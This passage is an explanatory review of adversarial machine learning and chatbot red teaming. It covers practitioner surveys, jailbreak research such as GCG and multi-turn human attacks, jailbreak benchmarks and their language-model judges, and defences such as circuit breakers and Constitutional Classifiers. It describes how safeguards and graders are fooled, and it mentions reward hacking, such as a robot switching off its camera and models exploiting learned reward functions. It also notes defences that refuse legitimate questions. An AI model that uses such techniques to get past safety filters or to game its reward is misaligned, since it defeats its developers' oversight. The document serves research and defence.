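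About half the respondents thought an attack in the next 12 months unlikely. Those who dismissed evasion mostly said that an attacker could not reach the model's inputs, that the attack made no sense for their product, or that nobody would bother. Respondents who knew more about adversarial machine learning were more worried, which could mean that the others underestimated the danger or that specialists overrate their own subject. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) found that companies give outsiders little access to their models, which lends some support to the unworried. Both surveys are limited as evidence about industry as a whole, because Kumar and colleagues included no startups, and Grosse and colleagues recruited largely through their own contacts and online communities.

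### The criticism of small perturbations

Some researchers thought practitioners had good reason to ignore much of the literature. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reviewed more than fifty papers on defences that claimed to improve security. Nearly all assumed that the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers face that restriction, and compared the restriction with other rules an attacker might face.

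| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so slightly that nobody can tell | No convincing example found |
| A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks ordinary to a person | A disguise worn past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Anything that contains the required content | Spam and malware |
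| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

People who watch an illegal stream do not mind if the picture is cropped or has a large border, so the pirate does not need to make invisible changes. Papers on defences often cited an attacker who alters a stop sign almost imperceptibly to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the attacker could knock the sign over instead. That requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, and cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

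They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training can make this attack easier. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of unaltered images, compared with 4.8% for the same design with ordinary training. An attacker picking images at random would therefore need about 8 attempts on average against the adversarially trained network and 21 against the ordinary one.

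Gilmer and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, the strongest defence for digits at the time. When they changed only the background and left the digit readable, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They could also make it misclassify a digit by drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which took a median of six attempts and no knowledge of the network. These results show how little protection the defence's threat model gives against someone who only has to keep a digit readable, though they do not break the defence under that threat model.

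Ian Goodfellow was one of the paper's authors, and partly disagreed with the others. He argued that the sheer number of errors matters less to security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. On his view, a developer should estimate how often attackers will appear and choose a model accordingly. If a share q of inputs comes from attackers, overall accuracy is

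(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy.

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% on attacked ones, while an ordinary network scored 95.2% and 0%. The defended network is more accurate overall only if attackers supply more than about 15% of the inputs. For another form of adversarial training, the paper gives a break-even point of 7.1%, measured with a ten-step attack. A stronger attack could lower the defended model's accuracy on attacked images, which would raise the break-even point.

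Carlini and colleagues made the main reply in their 2019 checklist. They argued that robustness to small changes is "necessary but not sufficient", as Croce and colleagues later put it. Carlini and colleagues conceded that real attackers may have little financial reason to crash self-driving cars, but they also gave a reason for the research that did not depend on attackers. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a deliberate search might find it.

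According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow and his co-authors intended small perturbations in 2014 as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that its solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the solutions did not seem to carry over. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) announced a contest that removed the limit on how much attackers could change an image. Defenders had to build a classifier that could correctly label any clear picture of a bird or a bicycle that an attacker supplied.

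### Whether real attackers compute gradients

The other main criticism was that researchers assumed methods that real attackers did not use. When Kathrin Grosse presented a survey of practitioners at a research seminar in Germany in July 2022, several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". To check this, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, 2022) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

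Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the system had been uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The researchers found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. They looked closely at a few of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades.

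In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Research papers usually measure the difficulty of an attack in queries, which leaves out the attackers' time and skill. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

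A deployed model is also part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection had several layers, and the early ones blocked anyone who sent many trial messages. The system's response was delayed, which made it hard for an attacker to learn which change had helped. Graham-Cumming's 2004 attack on his own spam filter had needed that feedback.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove their title's claim. The phishing data were particularly weak evidence for it because they covered only pages the detector was uncertain about. If an attacker had followed Biggio and Roli's advice and made the detector as confident as possible in the wrong answer, the resulting pages would have been left out. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, still repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of a real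 intruder using gradients.

Testers can have good reason to use gradients even if criminals don't use them, because gradients help them quickly find inputs that a patient attacker might reach by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models the less sophisticated attacker as running the same search with random changes instead of changes guided by the gradient. A developer who tests only with the crude methods seen so far will learn little about attackers who improve. Still, Apruzzese and colleagues' advice to deal first with attacks that are likely and take little effort was sensible for a company with a limited budget.

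### Red teams, catalogues of attacks and release documents

Companies that took the threat seriously mostly borrowed methods from ordinary computer security. Kumar and colleagues wanted developers to treat attacks on machine learning like other software vulnerabilities, with a shared catalogue of attacks, severity scores, logs and incident response plans. They also recommended red teaming, in which an independent team attacks a system by any means available to learn how likely a real attack is to succeed. They named Facebook as the first company with an AI red team, although Microsoft has since said its own began in 2018.

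In October 2020, Microsoft, the American non-profit MITRE and several other organisations published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Like ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used list of hackers' techniques, it arranged attacks by the stage of an intrusion at which they occur. MITRE renamed it ATLAS the following year and added case studies. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed these cases and questioned how much real-world risk many of them showed. In some, academics had attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. For such cases, the paper recommends changing the surrounding system as a cheaper remedy than making the model robust.

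The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) circulated a draft taxonomy in 2019 to establish common terms, and published a full version in January 2024. The March 2025 edition keeps evasion and poisoning, the categories that Barreno and colleagues distinguished in 2006, for models that make predictions. A separate part on generative models covers jailbreaks and prompt injection.

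Little of this research reached the documents that developers published with their models. The model card template that Google researchers proposed in 2018 covers intended uses and accuracy for different groups of people, but has no heading for attacks. OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for most of 2019 because it feared that people would mass-produce misleading text with it. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 discussed spam, phishing and disinformation, and who might attempt them. In both cases OpenAI considered how people might misuse a working model, and it reported no attack success rate. It had not trained either model to refuse requests, so a jailbreak would have had little to bypass.

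### Robustness on the AI safety agenda

AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, at first left attackers out of their work. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) dealt with accidents, which it defined as unintended harm from badly designed systems, and treated security as a separate topic. Robustness was one of its five problems, but the danger it described was a change of surroundings, such as a cleaning robot trained in an office that might behave dangerously in a factory. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) observes that safety researchers continued to study most of their central problems without assuming an adversary.

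Reward hacking, another of the five problems, was closer to adversarial examples. In reward hacking, a system scores well on its formal objective while defeating the purpose behind it. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess could switch off its camera. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues connected the two subjects in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). Developers often train one neural network to judge another system's behaviour, and then train that system to get high scores from the first network. If the judging network makes mistakes, training will reward the other system for finding them, much as an attacker searches for inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that learned reward functions must be adversarially robust, and that developers should regularly test them for loopholes.

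John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who helped write the 2016 agenda "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," also helped write "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021), which listed robustness first among four areas of research. Like Gilmer and colleagues, the 2021 paper urged researchers to look beyond small perturbations and study visible changes and types of attack the defender has not seen before.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

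Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, wanted a method for systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), its researchers tried adversarial training on a harmless text task. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured.

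No perturbation bound was involved. An attacker could write any story and any continuation, as long as people agreed that it described an injury. The team began with a classifier trained on about 166,000 labelled excerpts, most of them from fan fiction, and then went through three rounds of attack and retraining:

- contractors wrote examples by hand that the classifier wrongly passed as safe;
- GPT-3 paraphrased these examples, and the team kept the versions that still got through;
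- contractors rewrote stories with a tool that highlighted the words with most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

The tool used the gradient to find influential words, which gave human attackers some of the help that automated attacks on images have. Contractors took an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier with the tool and 20 minutes without it. After all three rounds of training, they took 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without it.

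Adversarial training doubled the time an attack took, but half an hour of a contractor's work is still very little for finding a failure that is supposed to stand for a catastrophe. The contractors' later examples tended to be borderline, such as a story that only implied a death. More serious failures remained, however, and the researchers found examples of direct injury when they made their own attacks with different tactics.

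Before any adversarial training, the classifier missed only 2 of 2,447 injurious excerpts from ordinary stories, and the final version also missed 2. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of this reliability to a strict threshold. They blocked any continuation that the classifier scored above about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, which rejected a quarter of the harmless excerpts. The language model could always generate another sentence, so readers judged the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests would be much less useful.

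The test on ordinary stories also shows how hard it is to measure rare failures. The team had people label 100,033 excerpts, and the best of its four classifiers missed only one fewer failure than the worst. The time needed to find a new failure distinguished the classifiers much better, although it depends on the attacker and their tools.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Classifiers in 2022 still made mistakes that no person would, which left open the possibility that adversarial examples would disappear as systems became more capable. The board game Go offered a test, because the best programs were already far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program specifically to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

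The attacking program won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo, not by playing Go well. In its main strategy, it lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided and beat such programs consistently.

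KataGo had learned Go by playing against itself, but an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. Adding examples of the attack to KataGo's training did not remove the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences: training on hand-built positions from the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a program newly trained to attack it. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring-shaped pattern.

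Go is in some ways an easy case for a defender because the rules are fixed, each finished game has a clear winner, and a program can practise without limit. But the attacker could train at length against an exact copy of its target, which the owner of a private system could try to prevent.

### Whether robustness matters for alignment

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Those who regard robustness as a separate security problem can point out that a misled classifier has no wrong goals, and that its owner may be able to keep attackers away. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) makes the second point philosophically, arguing that a system is safe if it can be expected to work in the conditions it will actually meet. An attack that is possible but unlikely in those conditions doesn't make the system unsafe, so securing access to the system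 can be as good as making the model robust.

A model trained against a learned reward function will tend to exploit the function's errors, even if nobody wishes the developer harm. Keeping outsiders away does not prevent this, and the developer cannot shut the model out without giving up the training. This problem seems the strongest reason to count robustness as part of alignment, though it applies more to networks that judge and monitor other systems than to image classifiers. Ziegler and colleagues had a different reason. They used human attacks to stand in for rare situations that ordinary training would miss, which helps only if the attackers find the kinds of failure that would occur in use.

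Another objection is that robustness may improve as models become more capable, in which case safety researchers need not work on it. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested this by comparing models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. More capable models tended to do better against older kinds of adversarial attack and on naturally occurring difficult images, but not against jailbreaks or gradient-based attacks on language models. The Go results are also evidence against relying on capability alone, since KataGo was far better than its attacker at every part of the game except the one the attacker exploited.

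## From red teaming to jailbreak benchmarks, 2022–2024

Developers began attacking their own chatbots before release around when they began training them to refuse requests. They took the method more from computer security than from research on adversarial examples. People or other models tried to provoke bad replies, and the developer used the successful attempts to retrain the chatbot. As in Redwood Research's experiment, the attackers did not have to stay within a perturbation bound.

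### Models and crowdworkers as attackers

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the attacker's role in red teaming. They tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They also used Gopher to write half a million questions for the chatbot, and a smaller classifier to check the answers. The classifier flagged 18,444 answers (3.7%) as offensive.

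The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for eliciting offensive answers. This raised the rate of offensive answers above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the model had learned to repeat one kind of question that worked. A high attack success rate can therefore reflect a single weakness found thousands of times, and a developer who wants to know the range of a chatbot's failures may learn more from an attacker with a lower success rate but more varied questions.

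Perez and colleagues avoided gradient search because the inputs it produced for language models were mostly unintelligible and revealed little about why a model failed. Their method depended on the classifier, which could miss whole types of failure. They recommended using the method to supplement human testers, who tended to find different problems.

At Anthropic, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 American crowdworkers to make chatbots behave badly, and published the resulting 38,961 attacks. At each turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices to train a preference model, which scores how harmless a reply is. The study covered models of three sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, and four types:

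- a plain language model;
- the same model prompted with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation;
- rejection sampling, which generates 16 replies and keeps those the preference model scores as least harmful;
- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to get high scores from the preference model.

The study is best known for finding that RLHF models became harder to attack as they got larger, but this trend appears only in the preference model's scores. The workers' own ratings of their success show no clear trend with size. The preference model's scores were not an independent measure, since RLHF had trained the chatbots to score well on them. The evidence for rejection sampling is stronger, because the workers also found those models the hardest to attack, although Ganguli and colleagues thought the models were often harmless only because they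 were evasive.

In Anthropic's earlier tests on a fixed set of prompts, the example conversations had made large models much less toxic, but they made no discernible difference against people who could adapt to the model's replies. Researchers had found the same with image classifiers, where defenses that worked on fixed tests could fail against attackers who adapted.

Ganguli and colleagues also found that people often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded, a difficulty that had never arisen with misclassified photographs. They had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations, and measured agreement with a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The statistic was 0.32 for five-point ratings that included the attacker's own, and at best 0.55 for yes-or-no answers from the reviewers alone.

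Although there were many attacks, about 50 workers produced some 80% of them. Workers were paid by the task, and some reused templates. Nobody asked for malicious code, and the data also lacked a type of attack that Anthropic's staff knew could succeed. When workers asked for instructions on making weapons or drugs, neither they nor the researchers could be sure that the answers were accurate. Ganguli and colleagues suggested bringing in specialists.

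### The GPT-4 system card

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, the document in which a developer reports, at release, the tests it ran on a model. Starting in August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk and law, who attacked early versions of GPT-4 and later ones with some safeguards. OpenAI used their findings to train the model, for example to refuse requests for help with dangerous chemicals. Its own staff attacked the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before the release.

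The system card reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured this with prepared prompts, which test how a model handles known kinds of requests but not how it responds to an attacker who studies it and changes tactics. OpenAI acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked and showed examples, but it gave no success rate and did not estimate how long an attacker would need. Redwood Research had published attack times for its classifier the year before.

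OpenAI also withheld the model's size, architecture and training method, citing competition and safety. It chose the published examples by hand to illustrate problems, and the system card did not cover image inputs or custom fine-tuning. OpenAI acknowledged that the experts mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and it described their work as useful but not a comprehensive evaluation.

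This was more than many developers disclosed. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared six red-teaming exercises, five of them by AI companies, and found no common standard for reporting. The organisers had published specific examples of harmful behaviour for only three of the exercises, and only Anthropic had released a full set of attacks, from its crowdworker study. Developers usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 mentioned red teaming eight times, but its definition did not specify who should attack a model, with what resources, or what should happen to the findings. Feffer and colleagues thought red teaming was valuable but warned that offering it as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater".

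### The public exercise at DEF CON

In August 2023, members of the public attacked chatbots in a White House-backed contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. In the White House's account, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) called it the first public event of its kind. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* reports that 2,244 people attacked the eight models on 21 topics over two and a half days. The slides *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* count 17,469 conversations, about eight per person.

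Participants submitted 2,702 of their attempts for judging. The organisers' report, as summarised in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, concluded that the chatbots were rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules but easy to push into making false statements. CyberScoop, a trade publication, instead stressed the wide gaps the event exposed in the models' safety systems.

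The figures cannot show how hard the chatbots were to jailbreak. Most participants had little time, and Feffer and colleagues found that crowds short of time concentrate on the failures that are easiest to provoke and may leave harder risks untested. The event introduced thousands of people to red teaming, which may have been its main benefit. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes how the organisers changed the format in 2024, so that participants worked in a setting meant to resemble a realistic model evaluation instead of hunting for one-off prompts.

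### Gradient search comes to chatbots

Meanwhile, researchers who had studied image classifiers were asking whether chatbots trained to refuse requests also had adversarial examples. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that the existing gradient-guided attacks on text mostly failed. They then tested the attacks on cases where brute-force search had already found a successful input. The attacks usually missed it, so their failure against the chatbots was not evidence that the chatbots were robust. Chatbots that also accepted images were easy to break, because the attacks could alter pixels instead of words.

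In *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two causes of jailbreaks. First, developers train a chatbot both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. Second, the chatbot understands far more kinds of text than its safety training covers, so it may comply with a request in an unfamiliar form that it would refuse in plain English. Attacks based on these ideas worked on every request in a collection taken from the developers' own red-teaming tests of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem unless safety training became as broad as the models' abilities.

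A few weeks later, Andy Zou and colleagues, including Zico Kolter of the randomized smoothing study, made gradient search work on text in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). There is no formula for how harmful a reply is, so they optimised a stand-in, the probability that the chatbot would begin its reply by agreeing to the request. Their method, known as GCG, searched for a string of text that raised this probability across many harmful requests and several open models at once. The strings looked like gibberish, but they often worked on commercial chatbots whose parameters the team had never seen. Success varied greatly from one product to another.

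This brought white-box attack and transfer, both familiar from image classifiers, into chatbot testing. Developers could no longer assume that jailbreaks came only from people with time and imagination. Yet gradients have proved less useful for text than for images. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the gradient-based search as extremely inefficient and close to random, and note that the strongest attacks on language models often come from human experts. Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who had broken many image defences, co-wrote the paper.

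### Three benchmarks for jailbreaks

By the end of 2023 researchers had many attacks and defences but no common way to compare them. Three groups published benchmarks in early 2024, each starting with a list of harmful requests, called "behaviours". Mantas Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench to compare automated attacks, and tested 18 of them against 33 models and defences. Patrick Chao and colleagues built JailbreakBench with help from Tramèr and from Francesco Croce of RobustBench. Alexandra Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT, mainly to improve how attacks are scored.

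| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 510, including some with images | 100 harmful, in ten categories, and 100 harmless | 313 |
| Attacks | A standard set of automated attacks | Any attack, with a public archive of successful prompts | A collection of published jailbreaks |
| Usual judge | A Llama 2 model trained for the task | Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters | A language model following a scoring guide |
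| Result for each reply | Harmful or not | Harmful or not | A score from 0 to 1 |

The main result of the first two benchmarks is the attack success rate, the share of behaviours for which an attack obtains a harmful reply. JailbreakBench includes harmless requests to expose chatbots that refuse everything. Its archive lets others check a result or try an old attack on a new defence. Robey, who worked on the benchmark, also used its 100 behaviours to measure the speed and cost of PAIR, the automated attack he had helped to design. A successful jailbreak took an average of 34 seconds and cost about three cents.

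OpenAI adopted StrongREJECT for its reports, beginning with the 2024 system card for its reasoning model o1. For each request, OpenAI measured how safely the model answered under the most effective tenth of the jailbreaks. This is closer to the worst case than an average over all the jailbreaks, and the GPT-4 system card had lacked this kind of number. But the jailbreaks were public, so OpenAI could study them while training the model.

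### How a language-model judge can mislead

A benchmark that runs many attacks on hundreds of requests produces too many replies for researchers to read. Zou and colleagues searched the replies for stock refusal phrases and counted an attack as successful if they found none. Most later studies have used a language model as judge, giving it the request and the reply and asking whether the reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues describe three ways this can go wrong.

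Many judges count any reply that is not a refusal as harmful. A jailbroken chatbot may agree to help and then produce something vague, wrong or unrelated, which is no use to a criminal. StrongREJECT's grader therefore asks whether the chatbot refused, and rates the reply from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. A refusal scores 0, and any other reply scores

(specific + convincing − 2) / 8.

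An answer that complies but contains nothing useful, rated 1 on both scales, also scores 0, while one rated 2 for specificity and 4 for persuasiveness scores 0.5. Using this scoring, Souly and colleagues found that many published jailbreaks were much less effective than reported, partly because some of them also made the model less capable.

Judges are models too, so attackers can fool them. An automated attack that searches for text the judge marks as harmful may settle on harmless text that the judge mislabels, and an attacker trying to avoid detection may get harmful text past the judge. Hendrycks and colleagues described this problem for learned reward functions in 2021.

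The third error arises when a defence includes a filter that resembles the judge. Suppose an attack draws 100 harmful replies from a chatbot, and the chatbot's output filter blocks 80 of them. The true success rate is 20%. A judge that misses the same replies as the filter will label the remaining 20 harmless and report 0%. An unrelated judge that also misses one harmful reply in five would report about 16%. This error matters more as developers add separate classifiers to screen a model's replies.

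Checking judges against people helps, and JailbreakBench compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts. But people are an imperfect standard too. Rando and colleagues observe that someone without specialist knowledge cannot tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. Anthropic's crowdworker study had the same difficulty.

### Circuit breakers, a defence and its re-test

In June 2024 Zou and colleagues, including researchers at the company Gray Swan AI, proposed a defence called circuit breakers. Refusal training teaches a chatbot to recognise harmful requests, but attackers keep finding new ways to disguise them. Circuit breakers instead act on the model's internal state while it is writing a harmful reply, regardless of how the attacker elicited that reply.

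As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called a representation. The defence trains a copy of the model to change its representations of harmful text and keep those of ordinary text. In simplified form, the training minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

max(0, cosine similarity of old and new representations), on harmful text, and

distance between old and new representations, on ordinary text.

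Cosine similarity is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the first term falls to zero once the new representation of harmful text is at right angles to the old one. A model trained this way tends to produce gibberish when it starts to write something harmful. Because the training uses no particular attack, its designers expected it to work against attacks they had not seen, and the automated attacks they tried had little success.

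In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI (2024) objected that these attacks lasted only one turn, while real users can keep talking. They tested four defended versions of a Llama 3 model on 240 HarmBench behaviours. Two used circuit breakers, one an open model and the other Cygnet, a closed model from Gray Swan. The other two, LAT and DERTA, used different training methods.

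Professional red teamers attacked each model through a chat window, without access to its parameters. Up to three people could try each behaviour, each starting afresh with up to 30 minutes. An attack counted as successful only if it passed review by a human and then by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The researchers also ran six automated attacks on the three open models and combined the results for each behaviour, as AutoAttack does for each image.

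| Attack success rate, share of 240 behaviours | Open circuit-breaker model | Cygnet | LAT | DERTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2.9% | 0% (developers' figure) | 2.9% | 35.0% |
| PAIR | 5.4% | 0% (developers' figure) | 5.8% | 29.6% |
| Six automated attacks combined | 8.3% | not run | 10.0% | 68.3% |
| Human red teamers | 51.7% | 70.4% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Li and colleagues' abstract summarises this as a success rate above 70% against defences that had reported single-digit rates. That is right for Cygnet, and for LAT if each automated attack is considered separately. But the success rate against the open circuit-breaker model was well below 70%, and DERTA had already done badly against the automated attacks. More importantly, the automated attacks ranked the defences misleadingly. Cygnet had looked stronger than the open circuit-breaker model in those tests, but people broke Cygnet more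 often.

These numbers would have been a warning sign under the 2019 checklist for image defences, because GCG had full access to the model and still did far worse than people typing into a chat window. The comparison isn't exact, because the red teamers had several turns and GCG had one. About 92% of the red teamers' successful attacks on HarmBench behaviours took more than one turn, so testing only single messages leaves out most of these attacks.

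Li and colleagues caution that the table is not a fair comparison of human and automated attacks. Human testing cost orders of magnitude more, and the automated attacks might have done better with the same budget. They took the Cygnet figures from a paper by its developers, who may have used a different system prompt. The study also cannot separate the effect of extra turns from that of human skill or repeated attempts. The defences are still weak despite these caveats. Successful attacks took an average of 13 to 17 minutes, and a criminal who wants one answer can spend far longer.

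The human study also checked GPT-4o's performance as a judge. Reviewers read all 464 replies to automated attacks that GPT-4o had marked as harmful, and found that it often accepted incomplete answers, harmful text unrelated to the request, or text merely repeated from the prompt. It also rejected between 6% and 12% of the human jailbreaks that reviewers had approved. The researchers excluded these jailbreaks, so their human success rates are probably slightly too low.

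Some red teamers thought the defences too strict to be useful. One reported that the open circuit-breaker model also broke down on legitimate questions about sensitive subjects, and another said they would not want to use any of the models. These are only a few people's impressions, but they concern how useful the defended models are to ordinary users, which attack success rates do not measure.

In July 2024, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler had already reported breaking the open model protected by circuit breakers on every request they tried. They used an improved attack that changes the numbers that a model converts its input words into. Unlike the red teamers' methods, this attack requires a copy of the model, so it matters for models that anyone can download but not for a chatbot on a company's servers.

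### The benchmarks since 2024

Li and colleagues published 537 of the successful conversations, without the models' replies, so that others could test and train against them. Those conversations are now a fixed set, and a defence that stops them may still fail against new attacks from the same red teamers. Published jailbreaks become less useful as tests for the same reason. By the time OpenAI released its GPT-5 system card in August 2025, its leading models scored so close to perfect on a test adapted from StrongREJECT that the results barely distinguished them. Yet in a 2025 re-test, adaptive attacks still broke most of the published defences examined.

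The benchmarks remain useful as shared lists of requests and for checking that a new model is no worse at resisting old attacks. But they are not a standard measure of chatbot robustness in the way RobustBench is for image classifiers. Rando and colleagues point out that there is no agreed bound on jailbreaks, and that companies update their chatbots without notice, so researchers may be unable to repeat earlier results. They accept that newer models generally seem harder to attack, but see little improvement in the worst case, since most models still produce harmful replies under attack.

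## Safeguards around the model and the search for universal jailbreaks, from 2025

By 2024 developers had good reason to doubt that training a chatbot to refuse would ever be enough. They began to add other safeguards around the model, such as classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs, monitoring of users, and quick fixes after release. They also narrowed their aim, because a developer who cannot prevent every forbidden answer may still be able to make serious misuse slow and difficult.

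This aim suits biological and chemical weapons better than most kinds of misuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue that a chatbot gives non-experts substantial help only if it answers the great majority of their questions reliably and in detail, because they cannot check the answers. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI worked with biosecurity specialists and similarly concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of sustained interaction with an AI system. OpenAI therefore concentrated on detecting prolonged misuse instead of trying to block every potentially dangerous question.

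On this view, the main danger is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to give detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. Chatbot testers had lacked an agreed threat model, and the concept of a universal jailbreak gave them part of one by defining the attacker's goal.

### From written rules to classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to recognise harmful text. The developer starts with a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The constitution for chemical weapons allows explaining high-school chemistry or listing common medicines, but forbids helping anyone acquire or purify restricted chemicals. The permitted categories show the classifier where the boundary lies, which reduces wrongful refusals.

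Sharma and colleagues turned these rules into training data in several steps:

- a model with no training to refuse wrote requests in every category, then harmful and harmless replies to them;
- the team translated and paraphrased these texts and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks;
- a language model read descriptions of known jailbreaks and invented new ones;
- contractors supplied ordinary, harmless requests.

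This is adversarial training applied to the classifier, but language models produce the adversarial examples instead of the gradient search used for images. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules and generate new training data.

One classifier reads the user's message. Another reads the reply as the model writes it, and after each token (a word or part of a word) estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the reply off. Waiting for the whole reply would be more accurate but would make users wait too. During training, the estimate at each token is

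(1 − ω) × score at this token + ω × highest score so far,

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. At first the classifier learns from every token, which keeps training stable. Later the highest score decides, as it does in real use, where one high score is enough to stop the reply.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave red teamers ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, told them how the system was built, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people took an active part. The team estimated from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

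The red teamers submitted 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reports contained more than six answers at that level. When the team required the full detail, no single report contained more than five answers, though the best red teamer got six by combining several jailbreaks.

A language model scored each reply by counting the key points it shared with answers from an unguarded model. Many of the better attacks exploited this grader, some by drawing out very long replies that covered more key points, and others by asking a milder question whose answer overlapped with the forbidden one. The count of partial successes is therefore probably too high. One report seemed to show answers to all ten questions, but only because a software fault let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. The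 safeguard failed even though the classifier worked, which is a reason to test the complete system.

Refusal training alone made little difference on a sample of the red teamers' queries. A model without it gave harmful replies to about 16% of them, and the ordinary safety-trained model to about 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The initial 16% is low because the red teamers had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the classifiers.

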